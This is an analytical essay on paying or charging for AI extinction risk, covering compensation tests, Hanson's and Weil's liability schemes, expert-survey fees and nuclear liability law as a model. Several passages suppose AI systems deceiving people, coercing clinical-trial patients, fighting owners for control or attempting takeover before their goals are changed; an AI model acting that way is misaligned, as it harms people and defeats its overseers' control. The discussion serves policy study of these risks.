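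Hicks did not think victims must always be paid. He thought the victims of ordinary changes, such as new inventions, should have allowed for the risk, and that this was probably reason enough not to pay them. That argument fails for extinction, because nobody can save or insure against it. Hicks also wanted economists to make a habit of judging every reform as a package with some measure of compensation.

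The economist Ian Little made the obvious objection in 1950. He doubted that many people would call a community wealthier if a change made the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, even though they would not do so.

### Approving a change and its reversal

The test also has a logical fault, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) reproduces an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which a man and a woman would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

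| | Before the project | After the project | After, if she pays him | Before, if he pays her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2 wheat | 1 wheat | 1 wheat, 1 cotton | 1 wheat |
| Woman | 1 cotton | 2 cotton | 1 cotton | 1 wheat, 1 cotton |

The project benefits the woman and harms the man. She could give him a unit of cotton, which would make him better off than before and leave her no worse off, so the project passes. But once the project has gone ahead, someone could propose to undo it. The man could then give the woman a unit of wheat, which would make her better off than the project did and leave him no worse off, so undoing the project passes too.

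Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Gorman (1955) showed in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that this rule can still rank options inconsistently. A regulator could find that a licensed AI project beats a ban and that an open race beats the licensed project, without finding that the race beats the ban.

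Just and colleagues think such reversals hardly ever matter in practice. In Coleman's example, an acre can grow either crop, so the man could have planted one acre of each and avoided the problem. *Scitovsky Reversals in Benefit-Cost Analysis with Normal Goods* calls the conditions for a reversal "highly unlikely in reality". Just and colleagues also point out that a reversal can't happen if the winners actually pay, because then nobody has lost anything or has a reason to go back.

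A related problem, which is more likely with AI, is that Kaldor's and Hicks's versions of the test can disagree. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers, and Hicks's if the losers couldn't bribe the winners to give it up. So Kaldor's version depends on what the exposed people would accept to bear the risk, and Hicks's on what they would pay to avoid it. For the woman with $500,000 and a 10 percent risk of death, a project worth between $432,000 and $4.1 million to the winners for each person like her would pass Hicks's version and fail Kaldor's.

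### Running the test on everyone's lives

Hicks noted that no one can say whether an economy has reached the best position open to it until after the event. For extinction, waiting until then is useless. If everyone survives, the winners can easily afford to compensate people for losses less than death. If everyone dies, no one is left to pay or be paid. The compensation test can fail only if it is applied beforehand, to what people can expect to gain and lose.

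Imagine a world of 100 people who each consume one unit a year. One of them owns an AI system that has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody at once. If it doesn't, the world's consumption triples to 300 units. The owner keeps all the new wealth, or pays each of the others one unit a year. Using the earlier formula with risk aversion of 2, and multiplying by the 90 percent chance of survival, their expected well-being for each year is:

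| | No AI | Owner keeps the gains | Owner pays the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 4.5 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Each of the other 99 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4.5 |
| Everyone together | 450 | 406 | 450.4 |

The project passes Kaldor's test whether or not the owner pays the other 99, because he *could* pay them and still be much better off. If he doesn't, 99 people out of 100 are worse off, and total well-being falls by about a tenth. A utilitarian, who judges an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, would then reject the project even though it passes the test.

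The payment in the last column also can't be made until the danger has passed, because the whole world produces only 100 units before then. The test counts the owner's expected wealth as if he already had it.

A project can fail even this generous test. Above a 9 percent risk, no sum is enough to compensate someone who consumes twice the average, so the project would fail if the 100 included even one such person. Klein (2010), in *Department of "Duh"*, quotes a passage with the general conclusion that a project fails if it imposes a loss without consent on even one person who values autonomy so much that no later payment could make up for it, and that a large population will always contain such people.

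A strict requirement that everyone accept their compensation would also have blocked the repeal of the Corn Laws if one landowner had refused every offer. Economists avoid this problem by applying an average value to everybody, which hides the people who would refuse any sum.

### Whose probabilities

Suppose the AI system would add only 50 units to the world's consumption instead of 200. If the risk is 1 percent, as the owner thinks, the other 99 would need about five units of compensation in total, and the project passes easily. If it is 10 percent, as the others think, they would need 99 units, which is more than the system would add, and the project fails.

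Each person could use her own estimate of the danger, since she is the one who has to be satisfied. A person who has never heard of the danger would then ask for nothing, so a developer could pass the test most cheaply by keeping people ignorant.

Using the experts' estimate avoids that, but the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that experts have been wrong before, and that for everyone else the chance that they are wrong again may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, and thinks the risk is 10 percent if they are wrong. Her own estimate should then be 1.34 percent, about three-quarters of which comes from the possibility that the forecasters are wrong.

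Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that it is reasonable to demand more certainty when more is at stake. A man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, yet sensibly refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. So a probability that is good enough for a company's investors may not be good enough for a test that puts everyone at risk.

There is a case for including doubts about the experts in the estimate and for not letting the developer choose the number, since the developer profits if the project passes. Hansson would go further, because he doubts that people's reasonable attitudes to uncertain dangers can always be expressed as probabilities. Where they can't, nobody can run the test, so the project hasn't passed it.

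### Which benefits reach the people at risk

Claims that AI's benefits justify its dangers usually concern the most powerful systems. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think AI that greatly exceeds human abilities (superintelligence) could speed up economic growth by several orders of magnitude and perhaps stop biological aging from limiting human lifespans. They also think it plausible that the risk of destruction, including human extinction, would not be very small.

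If the claim is that the world's total wealth will grow by more than the expected harm, it is like the claim about the 100 people, because it relies on a payment that the owner could make but may never make. A utilitarian can defend the risk without mentioning compensation, but must show that total well-being rises. In the example it fell, because another 200 units did the owner very little good.

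A stronger claim is that everyone will gain. If AI doubled every person's consumption through cheaper goods, people with average consumption would be adequately compensated for a 10 percent risk without anyone sending them money. This claim doesn't rely on a hypothetical payment, but it has to be true of each person, and people's interests can differ a great deal.

Longer life is an example. Suppose safe AI would add forty years to everybody's life. Developers can build it now with a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, or wait twenty years and cut the risk to 1 percent. A woman of eighty with eight years left can expect about 43 years of life if they build now, and eight if they wait. A child with seventy years left can expect 99 years if they build now, and 109 if they wait. Bostrom and colleagues likewise note that people who care a lot about their own survival may judge a path to superintelligence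 by whether it comes soon enough to save them. The woman has good reason to want speed, but her 35 extra years don't compensate the child for the ten he loses.

Other defenders cite the gains to people who would live after the danger has passed. Those people can't send money back to the generation that took the risk for them. That generation could take on debts for its descendants to repay, but unless it does, nobody will receive this compensation. Extinction would also deprive future people of everything, so anyone who counts their gains has to count that loss too.

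### Whether gains and losses even out

Hicks offered a better defense of unpaid compensation in 1941. If a society always follows the test, people who lose from one reform will probably gain from others, so everyone should be better off in the long run. Suppose that each of 100 reforms has an even chance of bringing a woman $300 or costing her $100. On average she ends up $10,000 ahead, and the chance that she ends up behind is less than one in a million, so compensating her after every loss would create needless paperwork.

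Little replied that nothing guarantees this, since the same people might lose every time. But for small, unrelated losses, Hicks's argument is often reasonable, and most people accept something like it when a new road lengthens their drive to work.

The argument that people who lose from one reform will gain from later ones fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to gain. And if a society accepted ten projects that each passed the compensation test and each had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving them all would be only about 35 percent. A defender could reply that earlier reforms have already compensated people for the risk by making them richer. That might be fair for a one in a million risk to people in a rich country. It is much less convincing at 10 percent, and most of the people exposed live outside the countries that have gained most from AI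 companies.

Taxes are a more promising answer. Hicks supposed that governments would compensate losers from public revenue. In the world of 100, a tax that takes 99 of the owner's 200 new units and gives one to each of the others would fully compensate them for the 10 percent risk. They would need to be able to rely on the tax, so the law would have to be in force before the owner switched the system on and strong enough to bind him afterwards.

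Once such a law exists, though, the compensation is no longer hypothetical. A government's ability to pass one later does not help the people at risk. One country's taxes also could not compensate everyone, because most of the people exposed live elsewhere. Hicks adds that a tax may reduce production, and that economists should subtract this loss before they approve a reform.

### Hansson's objection to adding people together

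Hansson's main complaint in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) is that risks and benefits can go to different people. He describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbors bear all of the health risk but receive a much smaller share of the economic benefits. Standard risk analysis would approve the factory anyway, because it adds up everyone's risks and benefits regardless of who gets which.

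He contrasts this with economists' respect for Pareto's test, which doesn't allow one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. The combination is especially hard on the poor. If a rich man objects to the transfer of his money to a poor woman, economists will not call the transfer an improvement, but he may expose her to danger against her will if he benefits enough. The contrast is a little too sharp, because economists routinely use the Kaldor-Hicks test, which does let gains outweigh losses. The complaint is still fair against anyone who requires consent for taking money but not for imposing risks.

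Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. Stronger reasons can override this right, but he thinks that, except in rare cases, only the exposed person's own interest should do so. To justify exposing a woman he calls Ms. Smith to a risk, one must show why it is acceptable to expose her in particular, not only that the risk is acceptable in general.

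A fair system of shared risks could satisfy this. Other people's cars endanger Ms. Smith, but she can drive too, and the ambulance that may save her life uses the same roads, so she is better off with the whole arrangement than without it. AI development currently gives her no such exchange, because she imposes no comparable risk on the developer, and what she gets in return depends on what the company decides to sell her.

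The chemical plant passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if its neighbors receive nothing. Hansson would require the owner to show each of the 10,000 neighbors that she is better off with the plant. One simple way to do this would be to pay each of them more than $500.

Hansson's condition is stricter than McCarthy's. McCarthy allows a large enough good to other people to justify a risk, and then requires compensation. If a new medicine could save millions of lives but its factory put one unwilling neighbor at risk, McCarthy could permit the factory. Hansson would have to treat it as one of his exceptional cases, and he doesn't explain in the talk how to recognize them. The difference is smaller for AI, because both would condemn a developer that exposes people to a serious risk and gives them nothing.

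### A claim on the gains of superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They make this claim only to the extent that one accepts norms of fairness, because the paper tries to stay neutral between moral theories.

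They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activities put at risk, especially when full compensation after the harm is impossible. Their examples are cases where the victim has died or the culprit lacks enough money or insurance, and extinction would involve both.

The girl's claim to compensation is based on the risk she bears, even though the money would come from AI's gains. But she would receive her share of those gains only if she survived, so it would be ex ante compensation only if she had a binding right to it that she could sell or borrow against now.

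The paper gives two other reasons for sharing the proceeds of superintelligence that don't depend on the risk of catastrophe. First, nobody yet knows who will build it, and most people would rather have a reasonable income for certain than a small chance of a vast fortune. They would therefore gain from agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, much as people gain from insurance. Second, great wealth would make sharing more affordable. Paying everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year would take 5 percent of world output if output reached about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level.

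Such an income might also compensate people for the risk, if the risk is small enough. With risk aversion of 2, an extra $40,000 a year would compensate an average American, who consumes $56,000, for a risk of up to about 8.5 percent. But Bostrom and colleagues also expect superintelligence to replace most human labor. If the $40,000 replaced her wages instead of adding to them, she would be poorer than before and would not be compensated for the risk.

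They attach a warning to their principle. Inventors often create benefits for other people that they can't charge for, so making them pay for the risks they impose without rewarding them for those benefits could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. This is a serious concern for most inventions, and a government could address it by subsidizing useful research separately. But it would be a poor reason to let a developer put the girl in Azerbaijan at risk without paying her, because benefits to other people don't make up for the risk to her.

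## Charging developers without paying the exposed

Paying the girl in Azerbaijan would compensate her for the risk she bears and give the developer a reason to reduce it. If a government instead charged the developer and kept the money, the developer would still have that reason, but the girl would not be compensated. Economists call a tax or fee equal to the expected harm an activity does to others a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou.

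Suppose a government charges the chemical plant's owner $5 million, the expected harm to his 10,000 neighbors. A $2 million valve would halve the risk and save him $2.5 million in charges, so he installs it no matter who gets the money. But if the treasury keeps the money, each neighbor still faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, down from 1 in 10,000, and receives nothing for it.

### Who should get the money

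Extinction risk is like smog in that one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's. For harms of this kind, the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates found in a 1975 book that efficiency requires charging whoever causes the harm and paying the victims nothing, as Freeman (1984) recounts in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*.

The reason, according to Cropper and Oates's (1992) survey *Environmental Economics*, is that compensation can discourage victims from protecting themselves. Suppose a $100 gas alarm would halve one neighbor's risk, a reduction worth $250 to her. If the owner pays her for whatever risk she still bears, buying the alarm cuts her payment from $500 to $250, and she ends up $100 worse off. If he pays her $500 regardless, she gains $150 by buying it. Cropper and Oates therefore allow only lump-sum compensation, which doesn't depend on what the recipient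 does.

Freeman adds that when victims can't choose how much of the harm reaches them, paying them any fixed sum is as efficient as paying nothing. Nobody can choose how much extinction risk to bear, so the only waste from an equal payment to everyone would be the cost of delivering it. Whether to make the payment is then a question of fairness.

*Regulation via the Polluter-pays Principle* studies a rule that makes each polluter compensate everyone else for the damage it does. If every unit of pollution does the same damage, this rule produces the only distribution of well-being that both leaves nobody worse off and holds each polluter responsible for its own impact. A charge that the treasury keeps still holds polluters responsible, but it leaves some people worse off. Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that any rule based on costs and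 benefits should require compensation. He criticizes EPA for accepting some deaths from lung and bladder cancer among people who drink public water because preventing them would have cost the suppliers too much.

A regulator must also decide how much to charge. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) concede that governments can rarely measure the damage that pollution does. They suggest setting a standard for, say, the oxygen dissolved in a river, and using charges to reach it. This works because an inspector can test the water. A regulator could not run a similar test to find out whether the risk of extinction had fallen to an acceptable level.

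### Hanson's multiplier

The economist Robin Hanson tries to avoid estimating that risk at all. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson says he is less worried about this than some people, and wants a policy that would help a lot if the danger is large and cost little if it is small. He would make AI owners pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. They would also have to carry insurance and pay extra damages according to the formula

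D = (M + H) × F^N

Here *D* is what the owner pays, *H* is the victims' loss, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The AI improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others, or its owners monitored it negligently. If *M* is $1 million and the victims lost $4 million, the owner pays:

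| Conditions met | If F = 2 | If F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $45 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $405 million |
| 6 | $320 million | $3.6 billion |
| 8 | $1.3 billion | $32.8 billion |

Hanson added in June 2024 that the victims should get little more than their own loss (he wrote *D*, but presumably meant *H*), and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". If that recipient were all of humanity, the largest award in the table would come to about $4.10 a person. This would pay the people exposed while they were still alive, but only after an accident.

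Hanson hopes people could agree on the policy and then argue only about *M* and *F*. But the value of *F* depends on how dangerous people think AI is. At $10 million a life, a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. *F* would have to be about 3.4 for the owner to owe that much after an accident that meets all eight conditions. For a 1 percent chance of extinction, it would have to be about 10.6. Hanson's formula still has the advantage that the large multipliers apply only after an accident that shows the warning signs, so an owner whose AI never shows them pays little.

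Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide. In a LessWrong reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, the writer recalls first seeing the scheme as a near-total ban on human-level AI. On reflection, the writer preferred it to a ban and suggested making the most ambitious laboratories insure themselves for $10 billion to $100 billion.

### Weil's punitive damages

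Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, finds Hanson's formula arbitrary. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he objects that the formula weights every condition equally and that an AI may only "sorta kinda" improve itself. He would base the extra damages on the risk itself.

Weil first wants strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if nobody can show it was careless. In an ordinary negligence suit, a court would ask how a company built its AI system but not whether it should have built one. Courts treat road accidents the same way, asking whether the driver was speeding but not whether she needed to make the trip.

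He would then add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The AI can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that the system misbehaved in such a limited way. If using it also carried a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the company pay a millionth of the value of human extinction, spread over the smaller harms related to that risk. Each patient would receive

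N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect damages for, which is $80 billion if the calculation counts only people alive now. *C_P* is the patient's own loss, and *C_T* is all the harm the company should have expected to pay for in ordinary suits. *E_P* measures how far precautions against her injury would also have reduced the extinction risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut it by only 10 percent. *E_A* is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

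Suppose a patient lost $500,000, the company should have expected $1 billion of ordinary harm, and her injury was about as closely related to the extinction risk as the other patients' injuries were. She would receive $40 million on top of her $500,000. Two thousand such patients would collect the whole $80 billion, and nobody else would get anything, although everyone bore the same extinction risk. An equal split among 8 billion people would give each person $10, which is the VSL price of a one-in-a-million risk. The total is right for ex ante compensation, but the money goes to the wrong people. Weil wants the law to make companies as cautious as they would be if they owned the world, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who receives the money.

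Collecting $80 billion would be difficult. As Weil understands it, liability policies currently stop at about $10 billion, which at $10 million a life covers a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, if it came from one company, would mean damages of $304 trillion. Weil argues in Noema that ordinary damages fail for the largest disasters because a bankrupt company has no reason to avoid causing still more harm. The punitive damages he proposes have the same weakness at any risk large enough for them to bankrupt the company. He would therefore require insurance before a company can use the system, so a company that nobody will insure has to wait. For large risks, then, the main protection would be the insurance requirement, which would stop the project.

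American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they have also been reluctant to allow large multiples of the victim's loss, though some precedents support such awards. The patient's award would be 80 times her loss. Weil thinks courts have the power to change the rules but probably won't, so he looks to legislatures to change them. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would outline the plan.

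### Near misses that never happen

Hanson's and Weil's schemes collect money only if a smaller accident comes first. Hanson thinks smaller accidents are likely because an AI takeover requires so many things to go wrong. He expects many AIs to fail for every one that succeeds, perhaps because someone notices their plans. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even a capable system might act too early, because its developers might change its goals if it waited. But he accepted that if some kinds of disaster have no near misses, governments will need other policies to prevent them.

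Companies need to expect such suits, but they don't need to lose many. The rarer the suits are, the larger each award must be. If the chance of a near miss before a catastrophe were only 10 percent, the awards after a near miss would have to total $800 billion to keep the company's expected bill at $80 billion. Liability therefore works best for dangers that are likely to produce near misses before a catastrophe.

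A company could also prevent the smaller harms without reducing the larger risk. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this is a problem and says his formula must therefore give heavy weight to the link between the two. Suppose the company running the clinical trial installs a filter that stops half of the AI's lies to patients but leaves the extinction risk unchanged. The ordinary harm falls to $500 million, so each remaining patient's award doubles to $80 million, and the company still expects to pay $80 billion. But if the filter stops all the lies, nobody has grounds to sue, and the company pays nothing.

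Hanson's formula is easier to evade, because a company that removes any one condition divides its bill by *F*, even if its AI is no safer. But he counts negligent monitoring as a condition, so a company that stopped looking for deception could pay more.

### Trout's survey

A fee that falls due before any accident avoids both problems, but someone has to estimate the risk. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds this is the main disadvantage of a tax. A court only has to measure the damage to make an oil company pay for a spill, while a tax has to reflect the strength of each tanker's hull and the skill of its crew. If the tax ignores precautions, companies in his model take none. But a tax has the advantage when injurers can escape being sued. The best combination he finds is full liability plus a tax for the harm that suits would miss. Nobody can sue after an extinction,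 so by this reasoning the tax should cover all the expected harm from it.

Trout's compulsory fee on each large training run is a charge of this kind. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and the survey of experts would supply the probabilities. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards the experts for honest answers, works like this:

1. The agency asks how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within, say, ten years. Suppose the possible answers are "under 1 percent" and "1 percent or more".
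2. Each expert chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each one.
3. The agency compares the predictions with the results. Suppose 40 percent of the experts chose "1 percent or more", but on average they had predicted that only 25 percent would.
4. That answer was surprisingly common, so the experts who gave it earn a bonus. Their score is the logarithm of 40 ÷ 25, or about 0.47. The experts who chose the lower answer score the logarithm of 60 ÷ 75, or about −0.22.

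Experts can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects that answer to be more common than an optimist does. She therefore thinks the group will underestimate how common it is, so giving it should earn her a bonus.

Developers who took the survey could report a risk without revealing the secrets behind it, but they would have a reason to understate it because they want low fees. Trout's first remedy is to make the bonuses much larger. If the risk of extinction were one in a million, a company whose answer lowered the final estimate by 1 percent would save $800 million on its own fee, so the bonus would have to be worth at least that much. His second remedy, ignoring a company's answers when setting its own fee, costs less but gives the company a reason to exaggerate its rivals'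 risks. Trout would also make sure that most of the experts were independent, fine those who colluded, and stop participants from running their own polls just before the survey.

Even if everyone is honest, the agency's choice of experts could change the fee greatly, because the domain experts' median estimate of extinction risk was almost eight times the superforecasters'. A survey can produce a definite fee by a published procedure, but nobody can check the result against past extinctions.

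The experts surveyed would need to judge each company's safeguards as well as its model's size. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. A fee based on size alone would charge careful and reckless companies at the same rate, as the nuclear indemnity fee did. Weil supports carbon taxes but doubts that a tax would suit AI, because every ton of carbon dioxide emitted at a given time does the same damage, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger. He adds that a regulator who could identify the dangerous system in advance could simply forbid it.

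Trout thinks Weil's scheme would give a worse signal. Juries would estimate the risk case by case with little information, and a company might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased toward high or low awards. This would be true if companies could always pay. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion, an average of $80 billion. A company with $50 billion will pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, so it expects to pay only $35 billion.

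### Safety research or cash

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through Quadratic Financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more money to projects with more supporters. To find a project's total funding, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result. A project would receive $16 million if four companies gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one company gave the full $4 million. A company could cheat by posing as four, so Trout wants safeguards against fraud.

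Trout's research funds would give money back to the industry for research that companies need in order to lower their fees. Cropper and Oates argue that polluters should bear the whole cost of their pollution, because subsidies draw more firms into the business. The research funds could likewise make it cheaper for new companies to start training dangerous models.

Research could still be worth more than cash to the people exposed. If an $80 billion fee equals the expected harm from a training run, the research it funds must remove more risk than the run created to benefit them more than payments of $10 each. That is possible because one discovery could make every later system safer. Viscusi (2023) similarly argues that stricter pollution regulation may do more for future generations than a compensation fund would. But research is unlikely to remove all the risk, and the people who bear what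 remains would not be paid for it.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute its costs and gains, and to fund oversight. The harms it lists include catastrophic risk, higher electricity bills, and lost jobs. It also describes an Ohio rule that already protects people from a risk AI companies create. Utilities build capacity for data centers that may never use it, which can leave households paying for it. Ohio therefore makes large data centers pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

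Faivre and Cen also point out that governments already know how to collect taxes and that the US Congress can pass them by a simple majority, which often isn't enough for other laws. They acknowledge that AI taxes would be hard to measure and that companies might move abroad to avoid them. They doubt that taxes are suitable for harms that violate people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. If McCarthy is right that people have a right not to be put at risk, the same doubt applies to catastrophic risk. A developer could then pay its tax and still owe something to each person it exposed, unless the government passed the money on to them.

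## Nuclear liability pools as a model

Nuclear liability law raises most of its money after an accident and gives it to the people harmed, whereas a Pigouvian charge raises money beforehand and the government may keep it. Writers who want to hold AI developers liable for catastrophes often use the American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as a model. Like AI, nuclear power began as a new industry whose accidents could cost more than any company in it could pay.

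### What reactor owners pay after an accident

The Act offered electricity companies a bargain. They had to guarantee money for accident victims, and in return Congress capped what they could owe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, no matter whose reactor failed. They owe up to about $158 million for each reactor, and 5 percent more if that is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion:

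| Source of money | Who pays | Most they would pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress, if it votes to | No set amount |

The owners have only promised the $15 billion, since deferred premiums aren't due until an accident happens. Even then, an owner pays at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full sum would take almost seven years. *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, lets the Commission ask Congress for money or borrow from the Treasury in the meantime, and repay it from the premiums. The Commission can also pay for an owner who runs out of money, and may take a claim on the plant in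 return.

Reactor owners are not liable for damage above the cap. Congress has committed itself to review any larger accident and take whatever action it finds necessary "to provide full and prompt compensation to the public". It has not said where the money would come from, though it kept the right to tax reactor owners. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, counts the government as the third tier of insurance. That overstates the government's commitment, because a future Congress could decide that less than full compensation was necessary. The only firm federal guarantee covers reactors below 100 megawatts, up to $560 million.

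The accident with the most claims so far was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has yet cost enough for the other reactor owners to pay anything.

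### Liability without fault, for one company

American reactor owners face strict liability. They must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so even an owner who followed every rule has to pay. Victims still have to show that the accident caused their losses.

Exclusive liability makes a nuclear plant's operator liable for an accident, whoever contributed to it. If a badly made pump caused a meltdown, the victims would claim against the operator, and the pump's manufacturer would owe them nothing. The victims wouldn't have to find out who was to blame, and insurers wouldn't have to cover the same accident in separate policies for the operator, the builder and the manufacturer. The American system has nearly the same result. Victims may sue the manufacturer, but the operator's insurance and the other reactor owners' payments also cover the manufacturer's liability.

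Most other countries with reactors follow international conventions that make the operator strictly and exclusively liable. Under the Paris Convention, which mainly covers western Europe, private insurance must supply at least €700 million, national governments at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The Vienna Convention, which is open to countries everywhere, has set a minimum of 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million, since it was amended in 1997. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation adds money from all its members when the damage from an accident exceeds what one member's own scheme covers. For an accident in the United States, it would add at most about $57 million.

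These sums are small beside the cost of Fukushima, where three Japanese reactors released radiation in 2011. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The €1.5 billion in the Paris arrangements would cover about a fiftieth of that. In the United States, radiation releases from three reactors at one site would raise the cap to $47.8 billion, a little over half of the Fukushima damages. Japanese law set no cap on the operator's liability, but the government still had to step in, so removing a cap doesn't ensure that the money is available.

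### The neighbors' lawsuit

In the 1970s Duke Power was building nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. An environmental group, a labor union and people who lived near the sites sued the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argued that a serious accident could do far more damage than the liability cap, then $560 million, would cover. They said Congress had taken away part of their right to compensation without due process of law, and had made the people nearest the plants bear a burden for electricity that benefited everyone. A federal trial judge agreed, and added that the cap encouraged carelessness.

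The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* lists *Duke Power* as the leading case among the 217 decisions that have applied this section of the law. The Court first found that the neighbors had an injury that entitled them to sue, because the plants' normal operation would put heated water into nearby lakes and small amounts of radiation into the surroundings. It therefore did not have to decide whether the risk of an accident was itself an injury.

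The Court asked only whether Congress had acted rationally in setting the cap. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and they wouldn't do so if one accident could expose them to unlimited claims. The Court accepted the $560 million figure because any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, a costlier accident seemed very unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one happened. It did not think the cap would make companies careless, because they still had to satisfy the regulator and would themselves lose a great deal in an accident. It also thought the neighbors had received a fair substitute for what they lost. The Act gave them an assured fund and removed the need to prove fault, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might have taken years and ended with a bankrupt utility.

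That comparison assumes the plant would be there anyway. Yet the Court let the neighbors sue partly because it accepted that, without the Act, Duke Power probably would not have finished the plants. The neighbors could have replied that their alternative to a capped claim was having no reactor nearby and needing no compensation. The Court's answer is a reasonable defense of Congress's right to choose nuclear power for the country, but it does much less to settle what the country then owes the people it chose to expose to the risk.

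### What the neighbors receive for being exposed

People who live near a reactor receive nothing unless an accident harms them. Any payments to towns that host nuclear sites come from outside the liability laws. If the owner of a reactor with 10,000 neighbors divided the $1.1 million annual premium among them instead of buying insurance, each would get $110 a year, and the first $500 million of cover would be lost.

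Under McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule, a reliable guarantee is as good as cash, so he could accept the insurance as full compensation for the risk of any accident it fully covers. The cap leaves part of the risk without a guarantee. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident on the scale of Fukushima, costing $90 billion. The expected harm is $900,000 a year. The $16.3 billion from insurers and owners would cover $163,000 of that, leaving $737,000. If 100,000 people share the uncovered risk equally, each is owed about $7 a year in cash, unless they trust Congress to pay the remaining damages.

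Critics of the Act call it a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of its largest possible accidents. Supporters answer that victims are better off with a guaranteed fund than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Both can be right, because the Act gives victims of small and medium-sized accidents more than they could otherwise count on but leaves the largest losses with the public.

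For AI, the largest losses are the main concern. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed two million people, the harm would be $20 trillion at $10 million a life. A $16.3 billion fund would pay about $8,150 per death.

### A capped liability for developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear rules to AI. Trout would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the way the system failed, or whether the event involved something like a biological weapon or a power grid. These developers would have to buy insurance up to a cap.

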